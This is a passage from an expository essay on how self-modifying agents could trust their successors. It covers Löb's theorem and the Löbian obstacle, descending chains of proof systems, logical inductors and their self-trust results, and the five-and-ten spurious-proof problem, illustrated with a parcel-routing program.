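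Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few lines. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result T*. Then T* proves that T does not prove φ, which means that the extra axiom causes no contradiction. So T* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

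Step 4 requires T to prove, for every statement of a certain form, that if the statement is provable in T, then it is true. If 0 = 1 is one of these statements, T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". This amounts to proving that T is consistent, which T can do only if it is inconsistent. Now let φ be the statement that every possible action is at least as good as the default. If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then by Löb's theorem T also proves φ, and the verifier will accept any action. The routing program could then prove in T that sending the whole fleet into a closed street is at least as good as using the old route.

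If T is instead an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it does not prove step 4, so the argument fails there. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. Because of it, the agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor, even one that differs from it only in having a better suggester.

The difficulty is in approving a successor in advance. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that has an assistant search for proofs in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. When a system approves a successor, the successor's proofs do not exist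 yet, so the system cannot check them this way. It also cannot work out in detail what a more capable successor will do, because, as MIRI's 2015 report argues, it would then already be as capable itself. The report calls this the Vingean principle, and it means that approval has to rest on general properties of the successor.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes the opposite failure. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press it or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it does nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never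 presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares formalize this reasoning. They give pressing the button a utility of 1, and waiting the utility of whatever the agent does next. The default action is to press. If T = T′ and step 4 is available, the proof from the previous section shows that waiting is at least as good as pressing. An agent based on ZFC cannot take step 4, so its verifier never receives this argument, and the agent presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox here, and a good solution has to permit safe rewrites without bringing the paradox back.

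The paradox depends on the goal having no deadline. If the agent has to press the button by step 10, then at step 10 it can no longer rely on a later version to press it, and it knows this at step 9.

### Partial solutions and their costs

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can take step 4 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is using T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. To show that all these systems are consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume, as logicians often do, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

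Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution very satisfactory, but the limit need not matter much in practice. If a designer started with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and the system rewrote itself once a day, the chain would last more than 2,700 years.

An endless chain is also possible, but it depends on how much each system proves about the next. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each system in an endless chain proves the next fully sound, the systems can have only "nonstandard models". This means they are true only of number systems that include infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Such a system may prove that the agent presses the button at some step, even though the agent presses it at no ordinary step 1, 2, 3 and so on. An earlier chain by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff has this defect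 because its systems are consistent but not sound.

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gets an endless chain of sound systems by having each prove less about the next. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them all. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The system Tₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

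If number n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, a computer can check, for any particular n, that proof number n does not derive a contradiction in ZFC. PA can reproduce this check, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove the same thing for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. This is why the chain does not contradict Gödel's theorem.

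If a system is consistent, its proofs of statements of the form "X never happens" can be trusted, provided one can check by calculation whether X happens at a given step. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that X never happens, but X did happen at step 500. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that X happens, by calculating the first 500 steps. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, so if it is consistent, X never happens. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". Agents with such goals can use these systems to approve an unlimited series of successors, which makes them tiling agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sense. The systems become weaker along the series, but Fallenstein shows that beyond some point a standard measure of their strength stops falling.

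This method does not cover goals without a deadline, such as "the button gets pressed eventually". If a system falsely proved that such a goal would be met, no finite calculation would expose the error. The method does cover goals with a deadline, such as "no parcel takes more than three days".

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise reward, provided that the reward at each step is computable and later rewards count for less, so that the weights add up to a finite total. Let r(t) be the expected reward t steps from now if the agent takes the new action, r_f(t) the reward if it takes the default action, and γ(t) the weight of step t, with every reward between 0 and 1. The new action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for every pair of cut-off times m and n,

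Σ_{t ≤ m} γ(t) r(t) + Σ_{t > m} γ(t) ≥ Σ_{t ≤ n} γ(t) r_f(t)

The second sum on the left is the most that the new action could still add after step m. If the new action is worse, some pair of cut-off times will violate the inequality, and a finite calculation can find that pair. So the claim has the same form as "X never happens".

No one can strengthen this kind of trust without limit. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the known result that no program can list an endless chain of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent systems in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A 2-consistent system is consistent, and any "eventually" statement it proves is true.

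Weaver instead changes what the agent has to prove before it acts. He adds a symbol □ to the language, where □A means that A is "assertible", or that there is a perfect rational justification for it. His rules allow the step from A to □A, but not the step from □A to A. This restriction lets a system prove that everything it proves is assertible without running into Löb's theorem. Weaver also shows that if the underlying axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. He then adds a rule that if A would permit an action, □A permits it too. With this rule, the machine can act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

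Weaver acknowledges that self-modification remains much harder, because the system has to approve every judgement its successor might make. One option is to let the new version prove theorems but not act, which turns it into an assistant. If the successor must act, Weaver proposes a chain of agents with slightly different requirements. Agent i may act only if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over (that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on), where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. The κ's can keep decreasing forever, unlike ordinary whole numbers, because they have no definite values and any finite set of these equations is consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

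All the agents can then use the same proof system, but none of them has to prove that the goal will be met. Weaver's conditions also seem to allow the procrastination paradox, because they require each agent to show that the next one will act in some way, and activating another agent counts as acting.

### The obstacle inside the Gödel machine

According to Fallenstein and Soares, a Gödel machine is nearly the same as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. To justify switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it would have to take step 4, which it cannot do. It could switch to machines with weaker axioms, but that leads back to the descending chain.

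The obstacle also affects the value of not switching. To prove a target theorem, the machine must show that the new program is strictly better than continuing to run as it is. But it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, its verifier could later approve any program, and by luck this might be the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot prove in this way that any new program is strictly better than continuing as it is.

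Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is compatible with this. It assumes that the axioms are consistent and describes what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine can prove such a theorem.

A system can sometimes prove that a modification is an improvement. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine is in the middle of a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward at every step. Even if the machine continued the set-up and later found the best possible program, it would lose reward in the meantime. It can therefore prove that pressing the lever now is better, without assuming anything about its own consistency. This argument does not cover most useful rewrites, because they do not reach the highest reward that any program could obtain.

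### Whether practical systems need such proofs

A paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implements a version of the descending chain in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy had the paper reviewed while considering a grant to MIRI, and its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one external review of it, which is favourable. As far as the reviewer knew, this was the first general-purpose, machine-checked logic to support reasoning about programs that check proofs about other such programs, to any chosen depth. But the reviewer noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that HOL did not yet seem to contain a working proof checker of the kind such a program would need.

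The two internal reviewers doubted that the problem mattered. One expected future AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps but do not work mainly by proving theorems. This reviewer thought that if such systems did rely on proofs, repeatedly adding axioms would allow any finite number of rewrites. The other thought that a system could judge its own reliability probabilistically, using the same sort of evidence that people use to judge theirs. This second reviewer still considered the paper a meaningful step forward and liked its model problem, an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

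MIRI had already conceded part of this in its 2015 report, which called it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, since people more or less trust themselves. But he replied that a heuristic that approximates a method that does not work probably won't work well either, and that arguments in which a program refers to itself and does the opposite are not specific to logic. He said MIRI studied the obstacle as a symptom of something missing from existing theories of reasoning, not because it was unwilling to pick a large number for the finite chain.

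Soares's reply has some support. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. So replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough by itself. But the reply applies only to heuristics that approximate a proof-based reasoner, and Soares gives no evidence that practical systems would approximate one. A company that accepts a 2% risk of a faulty update does not need a guarantee that every future proof will be correct. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent self-modifying system, drops the proof requirement and tests each new version instead.

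### Changes that come with a proof

Formal proof has become easier to use since 2016. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes requiring a self-modifying system to supply a proof with each change. A person, a search program or a language model may propose the change and write the proof. A small, trusted program called the kernel checks the proof, and the system rejects the change if the check fails. As with the suggester, nobody has to trust the proposer.

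Amin's example is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below it, and a program can request changes to the rules of the level that runs it. Changing the rule for how functions are applied to their inputs requires a proof, written for the proof checker Lean, that the new interpreter is a "conservative extension" of the original. This means, roughly, that every program that already worked still gives the same result, though programs that used to fail may now work.

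The system accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication. The expression (2 3 4), which had no meaning before because 2 is not a function, now gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, and no valid proof can exist.

These proofs can avoid the Löbian obstacle because they concern the interpreter and leave the kernel unchanged. Nobody has to prove inside Lean that everything Lean proves is true. The problem partly returns when a system changes its own standards for accepting changes. Amin allows this but requires each such change to be approved under the rules of the next level up. She lists the theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question.

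Amin mentions other properties a system might require, such as that a change keeps data types consistent, avoids unsafe operations or meets a written specification. None of these alone makes a change an improvement. A conservative extension may add a feature that nobody needs. Requiring a conservative extension can also block useful changes, since correcting a wrong result means changing the behaviour of a program that already "worked". The new routing routine would fail this requirement too, because it is meant to return different routes for the same orders. A more suitable requirement for this routine would be that it never returns a route through a street on the list of closures.

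### What such a proof leaves open about the world

A proof can be valid even if its assumptions about the world are false. Suppose a Gödel machine runs the parcel firm's routing, and one of its axioms is that holidays make up 1% of days. It proves that the new routine will return the disastrous route on 40% of holidays. By the earlier formula, the new routine is then worth 0.9 − 0.209 × 0.4, or about 0.82 a day, which is more than the old routine's 0.8, so the machine switches. If holidays actually make up 5% of days, the new routine is worth only about 0.48, so switching was a bad decision even though the machine correctly predicted what the new routine would choose.

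Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They represent uncertainty about the environment with a probability distribution. However, their agent takes its definition of expected utility as given, and a proof cannot correct a mistake in that definition.

Observations help a proof only if the axioms connect them to the outside world. Schmidhuber's machine has an instruction that reads part of its memory and adds the contents to a proof as a theorem, so its proofs can use sensor data. If a traffic camera sends the code for "street open", the theorem states only that the memory contains that code at that time. To conclude anything about the street itself, the machine also needs axioms about how reliable the camera is.

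## Giving probabilities to computations not yet finished

People often rely on a program without being able to predict its choices or prove that they are good. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could not tell in advance which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. This is an instance of the Vingean principle, or Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about a greatly amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that no one could write it.

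The engineers knew that Deep Blue chose its moves by searching possible continuations of the game for ones that led to a win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that this let them predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. The principle can fail in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where no player can be stronger than someone who already knows perfect play.

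### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. A forecast that gives each of 20 legal moves 5% is well calibrated, although not very informative. A second player, RandomBlue, draws each move at random from the spectator's forecast for Deep Blue in that position. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder.

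For example, a game might contain ten positions with two plausible moves each, one sound and one losing. If the spectator can't tell which is which, they assign each move a probability of 50%. Deep Blue finds the sound move all ten times, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

The same can happen with delivery routes. Suppose the routing program has found two candidate routes for a certain day. One is worth 0.9 and the other 0.7, but only a long calculation would show which is which. To the program, each route has an expected value of 0.8, and the new routine is equally likely to return either. Multiplying the probabilities by the expected values gives the new routine a value of 0.8, no better than the old one. But if the new routine carries out the long calculation and returns the better route, it is worth 0.9. In general,

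E[U(o, π′(o))] ≠ Σ Pr(π′(o) = a) · E[U(o, a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. The right side is the value of a routine that picks a route by tossing a coin. The left side also takes into account that the routine's choice depends on which route is better. For a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of the available facts, the two sides would be equal, because such a reasoner would already know which route was better.

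The spectator should also react differently to surprising moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue. A low probability for a move means that the spectator expected Deep Blue to rate some other move higher. If Deep Blue plays it, the move is probably better than it looked, and the spectator should raise their estimate of Deep Blue's chances. If RandomBlue plays the same move, RandomBlue has probably drawn a bad one.

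This way of interpreting surprises depends on how much reason there is to think the program is competent. Suppose a sound routing routine returns an absurd-looking route one day in 1,000, and a faulty one does so one day in ten. If the probability of a fault was 5% beforehand, one absurd-looking route raises it to about 84%. If the probability was 0.01% beforehand, the same route raises it only to about 1%, and the route is almost certainly better than it looks.

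In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky concludes from Vinge's principle that a proof about a successor can mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as the one that led to the Löbian obstacle. An agent faces the same problem when it decides whether to keep thinking. Yudkowsky remarks that a chess program able to reason about itself would not think for another minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it cannot know those thoughts in advance.

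If a program has no proof about its successor, it needs to assign probabilities to general statements about the successor, including its results and individual choices.

### Statements as shares

The logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 gives probabilities to statements about unfinished computations by simulating a stock market. Each statement in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor sets a price for each share every day, and that price serves as the statement's probability. If a share in "the new routine returns the bad route for list 17" costs 5 cents, the inductor gives that statement a probability of 5%. The days are numbered stages of the calculation, and the computing time can grow from one to the next.

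A separate program, called the deductive process, publishes proven statements. On day n, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The process is slow, and the inductor must assign good probabilities to statements long before their proofs appear.

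Traders are programs that try to profit from errors in the prices. The inductor must buy and sell at the prices it sets. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

In one of the paper's examples, a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. (The conjecture, unproved at the time, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.) A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled the first two statements, the trader is at least 53 cents ahead, even if it pays out $1 on the conjecture.

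A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues count a gain or loss as possible on a given day if it would result from some way of labelling statements true or false. The labelling must agree with what the deductive process has published so far, but the only logical rules it must follow are those for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 in the first nine days. From then on, each share is worth $1. After 1,000 days, the trader has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

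The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader may still make a lot of money, as long as its gains have some limit.

Traders can correct prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the deductive process has proved that the new routine returns either route A or route B for a certain list, but shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each pays $5 and is sure to end up with $10. If the inductor kept making this mistake on one list after another, the trader would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same strategy works even if no proof ever settles either statement.

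Shares can also represent results, which solves the problem that RandomBlue illustrates. A share in "Deep Blue wins from this position" may cost 95 cents while shares in its possible next moves cost 5 cents each. To estimate a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the value of the new routine's route on a suitable scale, the inductor averages the prices of k shares:

E(X) = (1/k) · [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k − 1)/k")]

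With five thresholds (k = 5) and prices of 100, 100, 95, 90 and 60 cents, the estimate is 0.89. The inductor can make this estimate without predicting which route the routine will return. Using only five thresholds can make the estimate up to 0.2 too high, so Garrabrant and colleagues use n thresholds on day n.

They add that some of the shares could represent the pixels of a webcam image instead of mathematical statements. A single market could then forecast both the code's output and the traffic, but they leave this to future work.

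### How the algorithm sets its prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so it is not obvious that any program can meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one that does the following each day:

1. List the efficient traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, and stops each program when its time is up. Trader k joins the market on day k.
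2. Combine their orders. The algorithm runs each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, reducing its orders so that it can never lose more than the budget. It then adds up all the orders, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b).
3. Look for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1. Suppose trader 3 could exploit the market with a budget of $5. The combined trader would receive 1/256 of that trader's unlimited gains, and all the others together could cost it at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

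The third step is circular, because orders and prices depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring traders to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price can change an order only slightly. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, then guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm finds a close approximation to them by trying one set of prices after another.

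### What the prices learn

The most useful property for predicting a successor is what Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows

where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n. A statement can be much easier to write down than to prove. Let φₙ be the statement that the new routine avoids closed streets for list n. Writing it down only requires copying the code and the list, whereas proving it may require running the routine for months. If the statement is true for every list, its price on day n approaches $1, even if proofs for the first three lists take 1, 10 and 100 days. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and start again.

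Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the series of theorems to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often offered no proofs. After verifying enough of these conjectures, Hardy could trust later ones that he was far from able to prove.

Provability induction applies only if every statement in the series is true. If the new routine fails on 3% of lists, and no efficient method can tell which, the price of a failure approaches 3 cents. If the rate is 12% for lists with many new customers and lower for the rest, a trader could exploit a uniform price of 3 cents, so the prices must come to reflect the difference. This helps decide which past cases resemble the present one, because the traders together try every grouping that an efficient program can compute. But the right grouping gains much influence on the prices only after an unknown number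 of cases.

An inductor also learns about halting. If an efficient program writes out a series of programs that all halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1, however long the programs take to run. If the programs provably never halt, the price approaches 0. Some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it, and for these the price of "this program halts" never falls all the way to 0, so the inductor does not solve the halting problem. But for a series of programs that never halt, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, even if nobody can prove that the programs run forever. That is usually enough in practice. The parcel firm, for example, only needs to know whether the routine will finish before the vans leave.

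Garrabrant and colleagues obtain a similar result about the axioms themselves. If PA is consistent, an inductor based on it learns to assign a high probability to the statement that no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA, again for any computable f. It can learn the same about ZFC, a stronger system. But the probability it assigns to the general statement "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1.

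The inductor's own prices are the output of a program, so there are shares in statements about them. For example, one such statement is that today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents. According to the introspection theorem, the price of this statement approaches $1 on days when it is true and $0 on days when it is false, except when the price of φₙ is very close to 60 or 70 cents. This margin shrinks over time.

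### "My price is below 50 cents"

That exception keeps the inductor free of contradictions. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and a share of χ is worth $1, so traders should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the share is worth nothing, so traders should sell it. If a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price, the inductor could not find a price at which that trader did nothing.

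A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents, then sell half a share at 50.5 cents and one at 51 cents. At exactly 50 cents, χ is false, but this trader does not profit because it does not trade. A continuous trader that sold one share at exactly 50 cents would also have to sell nearly one share at 49.999 cents, where χ is true and the seller loses about 50 cents.

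Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if there is one such statement for each day, the price approaches 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents, it approaches 80 cents. The price gets so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on, and the statement looks about 80% likely to be true.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give a human analogy in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely this claim is to be true: at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you a reason to be confident. As ten o'clock approaches, your confidence should settle so close to 80% that you cannot tell what the scanner will show.

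The inductor can therefore handle program C, which does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts. Suppose each day has its own version of C, which outputs 1 if that day's price for "C outputs 1" is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. The price approaches 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle answers at random about such a program. But a 50% forecast doesn't help anyone who needs to know what C will do. They have to wait for the day's price and check whether it is below 50 cents.

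### Trust in later prices

A system that is considering whether to keep calculating needs to know whether its later probabilities will be better than its present ones. By one of the theorems in the 2016 paper,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

where f(n) is some later day, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to nothing as n grows. If an inductor expects to give a fault in the new routine a probability of 40% next month, it gives the fault about 40% now.

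The equation alone is not a reason to rely on next month's figure. In the 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% and is sure of later giving it 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. The reasoner's expected later probability is also 50%, so the equation holds, but the reasoner would be foolish to act on those later beliefs.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

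P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where the bar means "given that", and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". The routing program's inductor might now put the probability of a fault at 5%. If it learned that it would put the probability above 90% next month, it would raise its present figure to at least about 90%. The program therefore has grounds for letting the inductor run longer and acting on the result. The Löbian obstacle rules out the equivalent in a proof system.

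The rough version fails for a statement such as "my price next month will be below 50 cents". Given that next month's price will be above 50 cents, this statement is certainly false, so its probability should be 0. The exact theorem avoids this by using a gradual condition:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)]

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later price is p or less, and rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. The inductor therefore has access to its later price only with limited precision, as traders do when they respond to the current price.

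### No useful deadline

All these guarantees concern the long run. If someone replaced the inductor's prices on the first million days with random numbers, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because traders would make a large but finite amount of money on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any finite number of days. So if the routing program has to decide tomorrow whether to switch, none of the theorems guarantees that tomorrow's price for the fault is sensible.

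An inductor's early probabilities can even contradict each other. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two statements, φ and ψ. On day 17, it might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% but ψ alone only 1%. By the usual formula, the probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200%.

It is also impossible to compute in general how long to wait. Suppose a rule took any provable statement and any margin of error and named a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of $1. For any statement, one could then search for a proof while also watching for a price outside the margin after the named day. If the statement is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If not, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price settles somewhere below $1, so it eventually breaks the rule for some margin. This procedure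 would tell provable statements from unprovable ones, which no program can do in general. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every logical inductor based on axioms strong enough to describe computer programs.

The algorithm's running time is a further problem. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for it and call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They also call it "abysmal". With 20 statements priced in whole cents, for example, there are about 10^40 possible sets of prices. To check just one set, the algorithm may have to calculate the combined trader's gains for each of the 2^20, or about a million, ways the statements could be true or false. It has to find new prices every day, for a growing number of traders.

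The algorithm also cannot focus its computing time on the question its owner cares about, even if the parcel firm wants a good estimate of q, the probability of the disastrous holiday route, and has no interest in Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest that a version with a narrow subject, a limited set of fast traders and approximate prices might work well, but they had not tested one.

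### Trusting a different reasoner

The self-trust theorem compares the prices that one algorithm sets on two different days. If the routing program replaces only its planning routine and keeps its inductor, the theorem still applies to the inductor's later prices, and the new routine is another program for the inductor to forecast. The theorem does not cover a rewrite that replaces the inductor itself, because the later prices then come from a different algorithm.

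Proving that the new algorithm is also a logical inductor would not help much. Two inductors based on the same axioms eventually agree on every statement that the axioms settle, but they can disagree for any length of time before that. If the new algorithm is fast enough, one of the old inductor's traders can compute the new algorithm's forecasts and bet on them, so in the long run the old inductor's prices will reflect whatever the new algorithm does better. If the new algorithm is too slow for that, the old inductor can learn to trust it only from its record, as Hardy did with Ramanujan, and an algorithm that has never run has no record.

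Later work on trust between agents and their successors includes the 2025 tiling results by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes logical induction as "one answer" to the problem of logical uncertainty. The survey introduces it after discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed amount of computation. Such programs treat all unproven statements alike, however likely they are to be true.

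Good forecasts also don't guarantee that a successor will choose well. A new version of the routing program might assign accurate probabilities to every statement about its routes and still send the fleet into a closed street, because of an error in the code that turns probabilities into actions. Approval therefore has to cover the successor's choices as well as the judgements Weaver was concerned with. A logical inductor is not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would happen if a program did something the inductor is already sure the program will not do.

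## Comparing the change with the choice not made

The routing program compares switching to the new routine with keeping the old one. Its current code and inputs already determine which it will do. To evaluate the other option, it has to calculate what would happen if its code returned something that the code does not return. Neither logic nor probability theory gives a clear way to do that.

### Why the false option has no obvious value

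A common method is to treat the action as evidence. The probability of a result B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

and evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility calculated in this way. Suppose the routing program has read its own code and worked out that it will keep the old routine. Then P(switch) = 0, and as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the formula gives 0/0 for every result of switching. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also condition on their own actions, so they have the same trouble whenever their model gives an action zero probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI, warns of a similar gap. If a question assumes something inconsistent with the system's training data, any probability could appear valid.

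Treating actions as evidence can also distort what an agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its actions and its observations. Each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, whether or not they are right about the world. Even in a world where the reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever becoming reliably certain of this rule. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic worlds.

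Causal decision theory instead sets the action directly. It takes a causal diagram, cuts the links leading into the action, and calculates the effects of each setting, so the program's reasons for switching don't affect the result. But someone has to draw a diagram that represents the action as a single point, while a real program's action results from the behavior of many transistors. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that some choices may need so much computation that the machine overheats, which a diagram without transistors may miss.

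### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on proofs can get a definite answer about the option it does not take, and the answer can be absurd. Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It has the full source code of itself and of its world, a tiny program that pays whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent this procedure:

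1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

One would expect the search to find nothing of the sort. In fact, if it is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The reasoning is as follows:

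1. Suppose S is provable. A long enough search will find the proof, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

All this follows from the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves S. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

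The agent has proved "If I take $10, I get $0", which is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking does not correct it. The routing program could likewise prove that it would earn nothing by switching, keep the old routine for that reason, and so make the statement true.

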